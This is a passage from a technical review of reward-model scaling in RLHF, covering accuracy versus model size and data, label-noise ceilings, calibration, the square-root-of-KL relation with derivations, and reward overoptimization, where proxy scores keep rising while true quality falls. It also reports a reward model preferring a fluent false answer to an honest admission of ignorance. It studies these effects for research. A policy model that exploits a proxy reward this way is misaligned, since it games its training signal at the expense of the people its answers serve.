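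The result is narrower than the common summary that preference modeling scales better than imitation. It rests on three ranked tasks, and the imitation models in the programming test had an advantage because their pretraining included a lot of Python. Askell and colleagues mention a study of mathematics problems, with thousands of times less data, in which a model that judged answers right or wrong did scale better than imitation.

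"A General Language Assistant as a Laboratory for Alignment" introduced a stage called preference model pretraining, in which a reward model trains on millions of free comparisons before it trains on any paid ones. The free comparisons come from votes on Stack Exchange and Reddit and from Wikipedia edits that reverted vandalism. When only 500 comparisons were available for the final stage, this pretraining helped models above about 1 billion parameters but did little for smaller ones.

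Turning each ranked pair in the free data into separate "good" and "bad" labels improved later accuracy by about 5 points with 500 pairs and 2 points with 5,000. Askell and colleagues think a model that has learned one site's ranking must partly unlearn it before learning another. All of Anthropic's 2022 reward models went through this pretraining, so the formula for helpfulness describes models that had already seen millions of comparisons. A model without this pretraining might gain more from each new batch of labels.

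### The trend on open models

Huang and colleagues measured the accuracy of their Pythia reward models on held-out Reddit summaries and on summaries of news articles, which the models had never seen in training.

| Validation accuracy | 1B | 2.8B | 6.9B |
|---|---|---|---|
| Reddit summaries, all comparisons | 62.8% | 66.9% | 68.9% |
| News summaries | 62.7% | 66.5% | 68.6% |
| Reddit, labeler's rating 1 | 69.3% | 75.8% | 79.5% |
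| Reddit, labeler's rating 4 | 58.0% | 56.2% | 58.9% |
| Reddit, labeler's rating 6 | 56.3% | 57.4% | 58.1% |
| Reddit, labeler's rating 9 | 69.4% | 74.4% | 76.5% |

Larger models were more accurate on both kinds of text, but not in every batch of the Reddit validation data. In one batch, accuracy rose from 51% at 1B to 65% at 6.9B. In another, it fell from 77% to 71% at 2.8B and recovered only to 75% at 6.9B.

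The overall gain was about 2.8 points per doubling of size between 1B and 2.8B, and 1.5 points between 2.8B and 6.9B. Improvement appears to be slowing, but three sizes are too few to confirm it. A straight line through the smallest and largest models passes only 0.8 points below the middle one. A curve that levels off just under 72% fits all three exactly, but this isn't evidence of levelling off, because a curve of this kind can fit any three points with shrinking gains. The line and the curve diverge only at larger sizes. For a 70B model, the line predicts 76% and the curve 71%.

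The four runs at each size differed by only a few tenths of a point, so chance variation probably does not explain the bend. The training setup might, because Huang and colleagues used one learning rate for every size. If that rate worked poorly for the 1B model, the gain from 1B to the next size would look too large.

The Pythia results replicate the finding that larger reward models are more accurate, but they are a poor test of Anthropic's formula. If the formula uses natural logarithms, it predicts a gain of about half a point per doubling of size, and the Pythia models improved three to six times as fast as that. But the formula describes helpfulness in dialogue, while the Pythia models judged summaries, the task on which Anthropic found no simple trend. All three Pythia sizes also fall within the range where Anthropic's curves behaved oddly.

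The effect of data probably doesn't follow a straight line down to small datasets either, since Gao and colleagues found that reward models learned almost nothing below a certain number of comparisons.

### How disagreement limits accuracy

Accuracy is measured against people's choices, and people disagree. Suppose random slips have flipped a quarter of the labels in a test set. A perfect judge would then match only 75% of them. More generally, if a model picks the truly better answer with probability a, and a fraction ε of the labels are wrong, then

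measured accuracy = a(1 − ε) + (1 − a)ε

With ε = 0.25, measured accuracy is 0.25 + 0.5a. A one-point gain in measured accuracy therefore reflects a two-point gain in true accuracy, and a model that scores 68.9% is actually right about 88% of the time. A curve may flatten near 75% because the labels are too noisy to show further improvement, not because the models have stopped improving.

How often labelers agree gives a rough estimate of their error rate, ε. If two labelers make independent mistakes at the same rate, they agree with probability (1 − ε)² + ε². Anthropic's researchers and crowdworkers agreed 63% of the time, which gives an ε of about 0.25 and a ceiling of about 75% on a reward model's measured accuracy. The InstructGPT contractors agreed with one another about 73% of the time, which gives a ceiling of 84%.

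A reward model can predict one worker's choice better than another person can, because it learns from many workers and their individual mistakes partly cancel out. Its accuracy can therefore exceed the rate at which people agree with each other. Bai and colleagues found that their largest reward model agreed with the researchers slightly more often than the crowdworkers did. They based these figures on about 320 examples. The reward models scored several points lower on those examples than on the full test set, so the sample may have been unusually hard.

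The Pythia results fit this account. OpenAI's labelers recorded their confidence on a scale from 1 to 9, and Huang and colleagues were puzzled that accuracy was high at both ends. A likely explanation is that the scale runs from a strong preference for one summary to a strong preference for the other. The midpoint, 5, never appears in the data, as one would expect if labelers had to pick one summary. If the scale works this way, larger models improved by 7 to 10 points where people had a clear preference, and by only 1 or 2 where they were nearly indifferent.

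Some of people's mistakes are systematic, however. If workers consistently favor longer or more confident answers, a reward model can learn the habit and gain accuracy without judging any better. Bai and colleagues tested their reward models on comparisons that Anthropic had written to represent helpfulness, honesty and harmlessness. The models chose correctly 86% of the time, compared with 75% for the average person. But in the few cases where the models were confident and wrong, the error was always a failure of honesty. In the worst case, a reward model preferred a fluent explanation of the US presidential election to an honest "I don't know", although the explanation wrongly claimed that 250 electoral votes are nearly all of them.

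Human judges may also stop noticing improvements. When Askell and colleagues asked contractors to compare prompted models of different sizes, ratings rose steadily with the logarithm of size from 197M to 13B parameters, then hardly changed between 13B and 52B. The researchers attributed this plateau to the judging, since the contractors had only simple instructions and an incentive to finish quickly.

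### Whether scores predict preferences

Reinforcement learning uses the reward model's scores, not just its rankings, so the size of the difference between two scores matters. A reward model is well calibrated if people choose the higher-scoring answer as often as the Bradley–Terry formula predicts from that difference.

Bai and colleagues found that models trained only on helpfulness were very well calibrated. Those trained on the mixture were slightly underconfident, meaning people chose the higher-scoring answer somewhat more often than predicted. Huang and colleagues found a weaker match on the Pythia models, where accuracy rose with the difference in scores but departed from the predicted curve.

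OpenAI's test was harder than Anthropic's. Anthropic tested on data held out from the same dataset it had trained on. In OpenAI's validation set, the summaries being compared come from 241 different pairings of models and human writers, compared with 47 in the training set. Huang and colleagues think this variety explains the weaker calibration. Anthropic's finding therefore holds for text that resembles the training data, which is how Bai and colleagues had qualified it. Reinforcement learning moves a policy's answers away from that data, so good calibration at the start of a run does not guarantee good calibration at the end.

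### Which judgments improve with scale

The largest test of scaling so far is *WorldPM* (Wang, Lin and colleagues, 2025), from Alibaba's Qwen team. The team trained reward models of 1.5B to 72B parameters on 15 million pairs of Stack Exchange answers, using the votes as labels. This extends Anthropic's preference model pretraining, which Askell and colleagues had studied mainly as a way to reduce the number of paid comparisons needed. The Qwen team measured the Bradley–Terry loss, which also penalizes misplaced confidence, and found a different pattern for each of three kinds of test.

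On adversarial tests, where the worse answer reads well but is off topic or contains a planted error, the loss fell steadily with more data at every model size. On tests with verifiable answers, such as code, mathematics and science questions, the 1.5B model did not improve with more data, the 7B model improved a little on some tests and got worse on harder ones, and the 72B model improved on all of them. On tests of subjective preference, more data did not lower the loss and sometimes raised it, and the 7B and 72B models performed about the same.

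Wang and colleagues attribute part of the subjective result to style. Early in training, their models were right 82% of the time when the preferred answer was longer and 57% when it was shorter, but the second figure rose slowly with further training. The models were learning to rely less on length, while many of the people and AI judges in the subjective tests still favored longer or more heavily formatted answers. After the researchers adjusted for style, the 72B model beat the 7B model on human preferences, but more data still brought no improvement, which they do not explain.

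They also fine-tuned ordinary Qwen models, without the Stack Exchange stage, on open preference datasets. The scores below are adjusted for style. The votes come from Chatbot Arena, a website where people choose between two anonymous models' answers.

| Test | 7B, 7,000 pairs | 7B, 800,000 pairs | 72B, 7,000 pairs | 72B, 800,000 pairs |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Human votes (Chatbot Arena) | 63.3 | 66.2 | 64.8 | 68.1 |
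| Helpfulness, labeled by GPT-4 | 74.3 | 78.7 | 77.8 | 79.3 |
| Knowledge questions (MMLU-Pro) | 63.6 | 68.0 | 70.2 | 79.0 |
| Science questions (GPQA) | 56.3 | 57.3 | 57.7 | 62.5 |
| Programming (MBPP-Plus) | 72.2 | 75.1 | 70.5 | 82.3 |
| Harmlessness | 72.7 | 62.9 | 69.4 | 60.5 |

With the larger dataset, a model ten times larger gained 11 points on knowledge questions but only 2 on human votes. The two datasets differ in content as well as size, which probably explains why harmlessness got worse with the larger one. Adding the Stack Exchange stage helped most when the fine-tuning set was small, as Askell and colleagues had found.

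In *RewardBench 2* (Malik, Pyatkin and colleagues, 2025), a reward model must pick the one correct answer out of four, so random guessing scores 25%. The best model in 2025, Skywork-Reward-V2, had only 8B parameters but averaged 84.1%, ahead of 70B reward models and Google's general-purpose Gemini 2.5 Pro. When reward models come from different teams, training data and method can therefore matter more than size.

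Malik and colleagues found that larger reward models did better on average in their own controlled training, but the gains were uneven between two of the models they released. The 70B model beat the 8B one on factual accuracy (81% to 74%), mathematics (70% to 62%), and treating equally good answers alike (88% to 76%). It did slightly worse on following precise instructions and on safety, and 4 points worse on spotting off-topic answers. The drop on off-topic answers conflicts with the steady improvement Wang and colleagues found on adversarial tests, though it comes from a single pair of models.

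The choice of starting model also mattered. Reward models built on the 7B version of Qwen 2.5 beat the 70B ones on mathematics, presumably because that model was already good at it. Both groups' results suggest that a larger reward model improves mainly on comparisons where more knowledge or skill helps, and that knowledge and skill help less when people are voting on what they like.

### Whether a more accurate reward model trains a better policy

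Askell and colleagues expected a policy's performance "to improve roughly in proportion with preference modeling capabilities". They reasoned that a policy can hardly learn to produce good answers if its reward model can't recognize them. Later experiments support this for best-of-n sampling, but the results for reinforcement learning are more complicated.

Malik and colleagues used 113 reward models to pick the best of 16 answers on seven standard tests. The correlation between a reward model's benchmark score and the quality of the answers it picked was 0.87. They then trained an 8B policy with PPO against 17 of the reward models. The policy scored 54.1 on a set of nine tests before this training, and DPO on the same data raised its score to 60.3. PPO raised it to about the same level with reward models whose benchmark scores ranged from 49.8 to 68.5. Weaker reward models produced worse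 policies, so benchmark accuracy mattered up to a point.

When the reward model and the policy were built from different fine-tuned models, results dropped sharply, even for some of the reward models with the highest benchmark scores. An earlier benchmark study, *How to Evaluate Reward Models for RLHF* (2024), had found that among the best reward models of the time, higher scores on the original RewardBench correlated with poorer results after RLHF.

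Razin, Wang and colleagues (2025), in *What Makes a Reward Model a Good Teacher?*, offer an explanation. A reward model's accuracy depends only on the order in which it ranks answers, but reinforcement learning also depends on how far apart the scores are. If one reward model scores three answers 0.1, 0.5 and 0.9, and another scores them 0.49, 0.50 and 0.51, both have the same accuracy, but the second provides almost no training signal. Razin and colleagues prove that the time needed to raise the expected reward by a fixed amount grows at least as fast as V^(−1/3), where V is the average variance of the reward model's scores for the policy's own answers. An eightfold cut in variance therefore doubles the minimum training time.

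The researchers tested this on a 2.8B Pythia policy, using a strong open reward model as a stand-in for the true reward. One of their reward models ranked every pair in the same order as the stand-in but gave the answers nearly equal scores. It improved the policy more slowly than models that misranked a third of the pairs of the policy's own answers. After one pass through the data, the variance of a reward model's scores correlated strongly with the rise in true reward (0.83), while its accuracy on the policy's own answers had a slightly negative correlation (−0.28). These correlations come from only a handful of reward models, including the one designed to be accurate and slow.

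Accuracy still matters in their account. The average of accuracy and variance predicted improvement better than variance alone, and with longer training the true reward could stall or fall under an imperfect reward model. In another experiment with public reward models, training on the one with the highest variance raised that model's own score the most, but without a matching gain in true quality, because the model was inaccurate. For best-of-n sampling, the size of the gap between scores doesn't matter because only the top-ranked answer counts, and a perfectly accurate reward model is always the best choice. This fits the strong correlation that Malik and colleagues found for best-of-n sampling.

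Razin and colleagues also show that a reward model's measured accuracy depends heavily on which answers are used to test it. A reward model trained on other models' answers was 76% accurate on those answers but only 59% accurate on the policy's own. One trained entirely on the policy's answers was 63% accurate on other models' answers and 66% on the policy's. The first would look far better on an ordinary benchmark, but it trained the policy less well.

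Two papers from 2026 study scaling by measuring the result of optimization instead of accuracy. *Revisiting scaling laws for reward optimization* (2026) used reward models of 0.6B, 1.7B and 4B parameters and labels from a 70B gold model. Each prompt had 300 comparisons, so increasing the comparisons from 600 to 300,000 meant increasing the prompts from 2 to 1,000. A formula based on the square root of a logarithm fitted the gains in gold reward well across model sizes, levels of label noise and optimization methods. Scaling can therefore be quite regular when a single model supplies all the labels, but this is weak evidence of how regular it is with human labels.

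Raychev, Lile and Rafailov (2026), in *Scaling Laws for Generative Reward Models*, studied reward models that give their verdict in words, now a common alternative to a numerical score. Some answered at once and others reasoned first. The task was creative writing, and the gold judge was a 32B model trained on Reddit votes. The reasoning judges agreed with the gold judge more often at every size from 0.6B to 14B, but the judges that answered at once trained better policies in seven of eight matched comparisons. With judge and policy both at 4B, the policy trained with the judge that answered at once peaked at 961 Elo points, against 803 for the reasoning judge's policy, a gap that corresponds to winning 71% of comparisons. The reasoning judge's policy then fell to 501. Some half-trained reasoning judges also trained better policies than the more accurate finished versions.

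The experiment doesn't show that reasoning caused the damage, because Raychev and colleagues trained one kind of judge by imitation and the other by reinforcement learning, and the gold judge answered without reasoning. A smaller follow-up with another judge was inconclusive. In their experiments, a judge's size predicted story quality more reliably than its accuracy did. Among judges that answered without reasoning, larger ones trained a 4B policy to write better stories, even when the judge was much larger than the policy.

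## Whether reward grows with the square root of KL divergence

During reinforcement learning, reward rises as the policy moves away from its starting point, which is measured by KL divergence. Bai and colleagues reported that for much of training, reward rises roughly linearly with the square root of the KL divergence. Under this relationship, doubling the gain in reward takes four times as much KL.

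The pattern is less informative about RLHF than it looks, because it follows from elementary mathematics for almost any small change to a model. A related result shows that there is a limit to how much reward any policy can gain at a given KL, as Anthropic had guessed, provided that very high scores are rare enough. Anthropic's other conjectures about the pattern remain untested, and there are reasons to doubt them.

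### What Anthropic observed and conjectured

Bai and colleagues saw the relation in all their RLHF runs, across all seven policy sizes. When every policy trained against the same 52B reward model, the lines for different policy sizes were roughly parallel. Smaller policies were harder to keep stable, and the team cut some runs short.

The paper describes the relation as approximate and places it in the early phase of training in one passage and in "much of RLHF training" in another. Bai and colleagues then offered several ideas that they labeled as conjectures:

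- The line might be an upper bound on the reward a policy can reach at a given KL.
- If the lines for different sizes really are parallel, a developer could train a small model with RLHF, measure a large model's reward before training, and estimate how the large model would perform after training.
- The straight part of the curve might mark the stage at which training only selects among behaviors the model already has, with new skills appearing where the line bends.
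- The relation might extend further if a different measure of distance, taken from information geometry, replaced the square root of KL.

### Why small changes give a straight line

Bai and colleagues also sketched an explanation, which a short calculation makes precise. Suppose training multiplies the starting probability of each answer y by 1 + εh(y). The function h describes which answers become more or less likely, and ε is a small number. Probabilities must still add up to 1, so h averages zero over the starting policy's answers. The average reward then changes by

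gain = ε · Cov(h, r)

which is proportional to ε. In the KL divergence the first-order terms cancel, because some answers gain exactly the probability that others lose. The first term that remains is quadratic:

KL ≈ ½ · ε² · Var(h)

Eliminating ε gives

gain ≈ ρ · s · √(2·KL)

Here s is the standard deviation of the reward across the starting policy's answers to a prompt, and ρ is the correlation between h and the reward. If training shifts probability exactly in line with reward, ρ is 1. If it also changes things that don't affect the reward, ρ is lower and the line is less steep.

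The calculation does not depend on human feedback or reinforcement learning. If r were the length of an answer or the number of commas in it, r would also change in proportion to the square root of KL. The main exception is a quantity that the starting policy already maximizes, since small changes to the policy then have no first-order effect on it. Seeing the pattern in another RLHF run is therefore weak evidence for anything specific to RLHF.

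Gao and colleagues found that without a KL penalty, KL grows approximately with the square of the number of training steps. The square root of KL is then roughly proportional to the number of steps, so a straight line on Anthropic's plot of reward against the square root of KL shows little more than that reward rose steadily during training.

Reward stays roughly linear in the square root of KL beyond the range where the small-change calculation strictly applies. Bai and colleagues concluded that most of RLHF training stays in the region where changes are small, yet at a KL of 20 nats a typical answer from the policy is about e²⁰, or nearly 500 million, times as likely as it was before training. The change to each word choice may still be modest. Spread over 200 tokens, 20 nats comes to 0.1 nats per token, which is like turning an even choice between two words into a 72–28 choice. This is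 only a plausible explanation for why the pattern continues so far.

### A limit on the gain

The upper-bound conjecture doesn't depend on small changes. Its proof starts from a standard inequality in information theory. If μ is the average reward under the starting policy π₀, then for any other policy π and any positive number t,

t · (E_π[r] − μ) ≤ KL + log E_π₀[ e^(t(r − μ)) ]

The last term depends on how often the starting policy produces answers with unusually high rewards. If the rewards follow a Gaussian (bell-shaped) distribution with standard deviation s, it equals t²s²/2. Dividing by t gives

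gain ≤ KL/t + t·s²/2

The right-hand side is smallest when t = √(2·KL)/s, which gives

gain ≤ s · √(2·KL)

This is the formula for small changes with ρ = 1, but now as a limit that holds at any KL.

In *Information Theoretic Guarantees For Policy Alignment In Large Language Models*, Mroueh (2024) proved the bound for all "sub-Gaussian" rewards, whose extreme values are no more common than a Gaussian distribution would allow. The bound then uses a constant that describes the tails of the reward distribution in place of s. It applies to both reinforcement learning and best-of-n sampling, and no algorithm can exceed it. If high rewards are more common than this, the bound is looser. For one such family of distributions, it has an extra term proportional to KL itself.

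When rewards have a fixed range, a square-root bound follows from a textbook inequality, with no assumption about the tails of the reward distribution. *Best-of-N through the Smoothing Lens* (2025) uses such a bound for a softened version of best-of-n. Mroueh points out that ordinary reward models have no fixed range, because their last layer can output any number.

Best-of-n sampling can be used to check the bound, because its KL can be calculated from n and its expected gain from the distribution of rewards. The table compares three distributions, each with a standard deviation of 1: a Gaussian, a uniform distribution (which has a hard maximum) and an exponential distribution (in which very high rewards are more common).

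| n | KL (nats) | Gaussian bound | Gain, Gaussian | Gain, uniform | Gain, exponential |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 0.19 | 0.62 | 0.56 | 0.58 | 0.50 |
| 16 | 1.84 | 1.92 | 1.77 | 1.53 | 2.38 |
| 100 | 3.62 | 2.69 | 2.51 | 1.70 | 4.19 |
| 1,000 | 5.91 | 3.44 | 3.24 | 1.73 | 6.49 |

With Gaussian rewards, best-of-n achieves more than 90% of the maximum gain in every row. Its gain divided by the square root of KL rises only from 1.28 at n = 2 to 1.33 at n = 1,000, so the plot would look straight. Best-of-n involves no training, which is further evidence that a straight line doesn't depend on anything specific to RLHF. Bai and colleagues had noticed the resemblance in OpenAI's 2020 results for picking the best summaries from a batch.

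The other two columns show how much the curve's shape depends on how the rewards are distributed. At n = 2 all three distributions give similar gains, as the calculation for small changes suggests. By n = 1,000 the uniform rewards have almost stopped rising, while the exponential ones have reached nearly twice the Gaussian bound. Whether the line stays straight over a long range therefore depends partly on how the reward model's scores are distributed.

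### When the KL of best-of-n is overstated

The KL column above uses the standard formula, log n − (n − 1)/n, which assumes that none of the n answers tie. Identical answers always tie. Beirami, Agarwal and colleagues (2024), in *Theoretical Guarantees on the Best-of-n Alignment Policy*, showed that the formula is only an upper bound on the true KL.

Their simplest example is a model with two equally likely answers, one better than the other. When n is large, best-of-n nearly always returns the better answer, so its KL approaches log 2, or 0.69 nats, while the formula keeps growing with n. The same thing happens in practice when a prompt has one obvious reply. When Google's Gemma 9B model was asked "What is the capital of France?", the formula was already quite inaccurate at n = 20.

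The error is small when no single answer is likely to come up twice, as is usual with long answers. The true KL is never larger than the formula's value, so published curves that rely on the formula can only understate how much reward best-of-n gains per nat.

Beirami and colleagues also proved that a best-of-n answer can beat an ordinary one at most n/(n + 1) of the time, as scored by the same reward model. That limit is 94% at n = 16 and 99.9% at n = 1,000. The win rate therefore flattens almost completely between 2 and 6 nats, while the average reward nearly doubles if scores are Gaussian. The square-root relation applies to reward scores and would look quite different on another scale of quality.

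### How well real runs fit

Gao and colleagues tried and failed to fit a formula to proxy reward, the score being optimized. For best-of-n, a straight line in the square root of KL seemed to fit but "did not work well", and the formulas they tried underestimated proxy reward when extended to larger KL values. They did find that proxy reward eventually grew roughly linearly with the square root of KL for both best-of-n and reinforcement learning, as Anthropic had reported, but with a bend at low KL and some outliers among the smallest reward models and datasets. Their experiments support the rough pattern but are evidence against using it for precise prediction.

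Other published runs show a less regular pattern, although they were not designed to test the relation. In *Dense Reward for Free in Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (2024), KL overshoots during an ordinary RLHF run and then shrinks as training settles, so the run's path ends in a hook. *KL-Regularised Q-Learning* (2025) varied the KL penalty and plotted each run's final reward against its final KL. The reward did not rise consistently with KL, which the paper attributes to noise in training.

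The most direct comparison between real training and the theoretical limit comes from Apple. Monteiro Paes, Mackraz and colleagues (2026), in *Theoretical Limits of Language Model Alignment*, replaced the upper bound with an exact expression. The policy that best trades reward against a KL penalty of strength β gives each answer a probability proportional to π₀(y | x) · e^(r/β). Taking logarithms shows that the reward equals β times the log ratio of the new and old probabilities, plus a constant for each prompt. Averaging this over the new policy's answers, then over the old policy's, and subtracting gives

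gain = β · [ KL(π ‖ π₀) + KL(π₀ ‖ π) ]

With Gaussian rewards, both divergences equal s²/(2β²) and the gain reduces to s·√(2·KL), so the best possible policy's gain is exactly proportional to the square root of KL divergence, which is generally not true with other rewards. Researchers can also write the gain in terms of the starting model's answers and their scores, which lets them estimate the whole curve before any training.

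The Apple team did this for two tasks, writing safe replies with Zephyr-7B and summarizing Reddit posts with Pythia-1B. They then tuned three training methods and recorded the highest reward gain within the KL range their estimate covered. GRPO, a relative of PPO, scores each answer against other answers to the same prompt.

| Method | Safety, gain | Share of limit | Summaries, gain | Share of limit |
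|---|---|---|---|---|
| Estimated limit | 2.76 | 100% | 0.387 | 100% |
| Best-of-n | 2.72 | 98% | 0.385 | 99% |
| GRPO | 2.12 | 77% | 0.282 | 73% |
| PPO | 2.08 | 75% | 0.187 | 48% |
| DPO | 1.69 | 61% | 0.218 | 56% |

The PPO figure for summaries leaves out two runs with slightly higher gains that Monteiro Paes and colleagues considered too noisy to use. Best-of-n's near-perfect result is partly due to how the team estimated the limit. They used 10,000 answers per prompt, and no reweighting of those answers can average more than the top-scoring one, which is the answer best-of-n picks when n is that large. But best-of-n also stayed close to the limit at smaller values of n, where this doesn't apply.

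Researchers had theoretical reasons to expect best-of-n to do well. *Asymptotics of Language Model Alignment* (2024) proved that best-of-n and ideal reinforcement learning become equivalent as answers get longer, under the simplifying assumptions that the model has no memory of earlier tokens and the reward is linear. In practice, reinforcement learning is further from the ideal than best-of-n. Gao and colleagues found that it used far more KL than best-of-n for the same amount of optimization, and in Apple's experiments PPO stayed well below the limit.

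Anthropic's first conjecture therefore holds in a narrower form. A square-root curve is an upper bound on reward when extreme scores are rare, but its slope depends on the spread of the starting policy's scores. A better method can rise above the line that a particular PPO run traces, so that line is not the bound.

### How much reward the comparisons can support

The bound on reward treats the reward model as given and ignores how much data went into it. Aouad, El Gadarri and Farias of MIT added the data in *Revisiting scaling laws for reward optimization*. Their limit on the gain in true reward is

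gain ≤ σ · √( 2 · min{ K, log(1 + 2pM) } )

where K is the KL budget, M is the number of comparisons, σ is the standard deviation of the true reward, and p is the share of all possible responses that are relevant to a given prompt.

The K part is the bound derived above. The M part comes from counting the responses compared: M comparisons involve at most 2M responses, of which about 2pM are relevant to the prompt. The comparisons provide no information about any other response, so a policy can do no better than pick the best of those 2pM. The expected maximum of 2pM Gaussian draws grows with the square root of log(2pM).

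If one response in a thousand is relevant to a given prompt, 300,000 comparisons cover at most 600 relevant responses on average, and the gain cannot exceed 3.6 standard deviations no matter how much KL the policy uses. Ten times as many comparisons would raise the limit only to 4.2. The formula also suggests optimizing only up to a KL of about log(pM), because the data can't support further gains beyond that point.

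The researchers proved that, with well-chosen comparisons, a policy can come within a constant factor of this limit even when the labels are noisy. Their construction compares every pair within a set of about √(2M) responses.

The proof relies on the strong assumptions that every response has an independent Gaussian reward and that whoever chooses the comparisons knows neither the rewards nor the prompts that will come up later. Independence is the least realistic assumption, because it means a comparison carries no information about similar responses. A real reward model is useful because it generalizes to text it hasn't seen.

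To test the formula, Aouad and colleagues used the proxies described earlier, each trained on between 600 and 300,000 choices by a 70B gold model. They had each proxy select among 8,192 answers to each of 128 new prompts and recorded the highest gold reward it reached at any n. They also replaced best-of-n with a reweighting of the same answers that imitates ideal reinforcement learning, and in some runs added noise that flipped about a third of the labels. The table shows how much of the variation in peak gold reward different formulas explained (R²) in four of their ten settings.

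| Proxy and setting | √(log M) | log M | √M | M |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.6B, exact labels, best-of-n | 0.992 | 0.990 | 0.803 | 0.571 |
| 0.6B, noisy labels, best-of-n | 0.951 | 0.954 | 0.775 | 0.537 |
| 1.7B, noisy labels, best-of-n | 0.963 | 0.957 | 0.743 | 0.511 |
| 4B, exact labels, reweighting | 0.970 | 0.963 | 0.721 | 0.476 |

The fits clearly rule out growth in proportion to M or √M. They barely separate √(log M) from log M, because the two are almost linear functions of each other over this range. Statistical tests favored √(log M) for the larger proxies with exact labels but found no difference for the 0.6B proxy.

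A good fit doesn't confirm the mechanism in the proof, either. None of the test prompts appeared in the training comparisons, so the proxies hadn't been trained on any of the answers they scored. Under the model's assumptions, using them should have produced no gain, but it did. The proxies must have generalized from similar text, and the theory represents generalization only crudely, through p. The gold rewards also weren't Gaussian. For the four prompts the researchers examined, the scores were skewed toward low values.

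The experiment tests only the half of the formula that concerns data. It records the best result at any n, so it doesn't test how reward depends on K. It also involved no policy training or human labels, which Aouad and colleagues leave to future work. The formula is a promising description of how returns from preference data diminish, but it isn't yet independent evidence for the square-root relation in RLHF.

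### Predicting a large model from a small one

Anthropic's second conjecture requires parallel lines. For small changes to a policy, the slope is ρ·s·√2, where s is the standard deviation of reward across the policy's answers and ρ is the correlation between reward and training's changes to the answers' log probabilities. Two policies therefore have parallel lines if they have the same s and ρ. This could hold for a family of similar models, but nothing guarantees it. A larger policy that gives consistently good answers would have a smaller s and, with the same ρ, a flatter line.

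Limited evidence suggests that larger policies gain less reward from optimization. Gao and colleagues optimized policies with 1.2B and 6B parameters against the same reward model, and the larger one gained less gold reward. The gap between proxy and gold reward was almost the same for both, so the larger policy must have gained less proxy reward too. They tried only two sizes, and the difference was clearest with best-of-n.

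No one appears to have tested the forecast by predicting a large model's final reward from a small model's run and then training the large model. Apple's method answers part of the question more directly, by estimating the highest reachable reward from around 1,000 of the large model's own answers per prompt. But this estimate doesn't predict what training will achieve, because PPO reached 75% of the limit on one task and only 48% on the other.

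### Telling selection from new skills

The third conjecture is also untested, and the mathematics suggests that a bend in the line would be a poor sign of new skills. The curve for best-of-n, which can only select among answers the model already gives, flattens when rewards have a maximum and bends upward when very high rewards are common. A bend can therefore appear when the model has learned nothing. A straight line doesn't prove that training has only selected among existing answers either, since a model could learn a skill through many small changes that each raise the reward in the usual way.

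Bai and colleagues called the distinction "perhaps ill-defined", and the problem is visible at large KL values. To move 20 nats from the starting model, best-of-n would need more than a billion answers per prompt. A policy trained to that distance may give answers that the original model would never produce in practice, even though it could in principle. Whether these count as existing behavior is partly a matter of definition. It would be useful to train a model on a skill it demonstrably lacked and check whether the curve bends when the skill appears.

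The last conjecture was to replace the square root of KL with the length of the shortest path between the two policies in Fisher geometry, which measures distance by how easily samples can tell two distributions apart. For small changes this length equals √(2·KL), so the two measures agree in the range where the straight-line relationship is best understood, but they differ for larger changes. If the path can pass through any distribution over answers, its length is at most π (about 3.14). For best-of-n, the length grows by 40%, from 2.16 at n = 16 to 3.02 at n = 1,000, while the expected reward, if rewards are Gaussian, rises by 83%. The substitution therefore makes the fit worse in this simple form. Restricting the path to distributions that the network can represent would allow greater lengths, but nobody seems to have measured them during an RLHF run.

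## Whether optimizing a reward model too far makes answers worse

A reward model's score is only a prediction of what people would prefer. If training pushes the score high enough, the answers can get worse while the score keeps rising, which researchers call overoptimization. Gao and colleagues measured this in 2022 and reported that true quality rises and then falls as a policy moves away from its starting point, and that a short formula describes the curve.

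The finding that answers get better and then worse as optimization continues has held up on open models, with several training methods and kinds of judge. The formula has held up in a narrower form, because a different curve fits some of the later data about as well. There is less evidence for the same paper's separate finding that a KL penalty has little effect beyond that of stopping training early.

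### Replacing people with a gold model

In Gao and colleagues' experiments, the 6B gold model from the InstructGPT project scored pairs of answers from the policy, and the higher-scoring answer was always labeled as preferred. The team trained proxy reward models of 3M to 3B parameters on up to 90,000 of these comparisons and kept another 10,000 for testing. They then optimized a 1.2B policy against each proxy, using best-of-n or PPO, and scored the results with the gold model. They scaled the gold scores so that the starting policy averages zero and the standard deviation is one.

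One of their examples follows a single prompt, the riddle "What is full of holes but still holds water?" A 12M proxy picked the best of n answers:

| n | Answer picked | Proxy score | Gold score |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | A muddled passage about mussels | −0.19 | −0.52 |
| 10 | A sponge | 0.23 | 0.48 |
| 100 | A tornado | 0.90 | −0.34 |
| 3,000 | A bore hole | 0.90 | 0.27 |
| 30,000 | A pothole | 0.95 | 0.55 |

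The proxy scores the tornado far higher than the sponge, while the gold model scores it far lower. As the last two rows show, results for single prompts are erratic. The smooth rise and fall appears only in the average over many prompts.

### The two formulas

Writing d for the square root of the KL divergence, Gao and colleagues found that average gold reward R follows

best-of-n: R = d(α − βd)

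reinforcement learning: R = d(α − β log d)

The coefficient α governs the initial improvement and β the decline. Both can depend on the proxy's size and training data.

The best-of-n curve has slope α − 2βd, so it peaks at d = α/(2β), where the reward is α²/(4β). (One caption in the paper gives α/(2β) as the maximum score, but that is the distance at which the maximum occurs.) The reinforcement learning curve has slope α − β log d − β, so it peaks at d = e^(α/β − 1), where the reward is β·d.

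The table works through both formulas with made-up coefficients.

| | Best-of-n, α = 1, β = 0.2 | Reinforcement learning, α = 1, β = 0.4 |
|---|---|---|
| Peak | d = 2.5, or 6.3 nats | d = 4.5, or 20 nats |
| Gold reward at the peak | 1.25 | 1.79 |
| Back to starting quality | 25 nats | 148 nats |
| Peak if β is a quarter smaller | 11 nats | 106 nats |

With these numbers, the best-of-n peak comes at about 1,400 answers per prompt. The last row shows why it is risky to use the reinforcement learning formula to decide when to stop. The formula's peak depends exponentially on α/β, so a modest error in either coefficient shifts the predicted stopping point by a large factor.

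The strongest evidence for the best-of-n formula is a successful prediction. Gao and colleagues chose the formula after seeing data only up to n = 1,000, then ran the experiment up to n = 60,000, and the curve fitted the new points well. Most scaling laws are tested less rigorously. But this sixtyfold increase in n raises the KL only from 6 to 10 nats and d by 30%, so the test extends the curve a fairly short way.

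The reinforcement learning formula has weaker support. Gao and colleagues fitted it to the early part of each run and checked it against the rest, but they had already seen such runs when they chose it. The formula also can't be right near the start, because its slope at d = 0 is infinite, while the previous section's calculation for small changes gives a finite slope for any reward. They acknowledge this problem and tried replacing log d with log(1 + d), which makes the slope finite, but that version predicted the later part of the runs substantially worse.

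### A minimum amount of data

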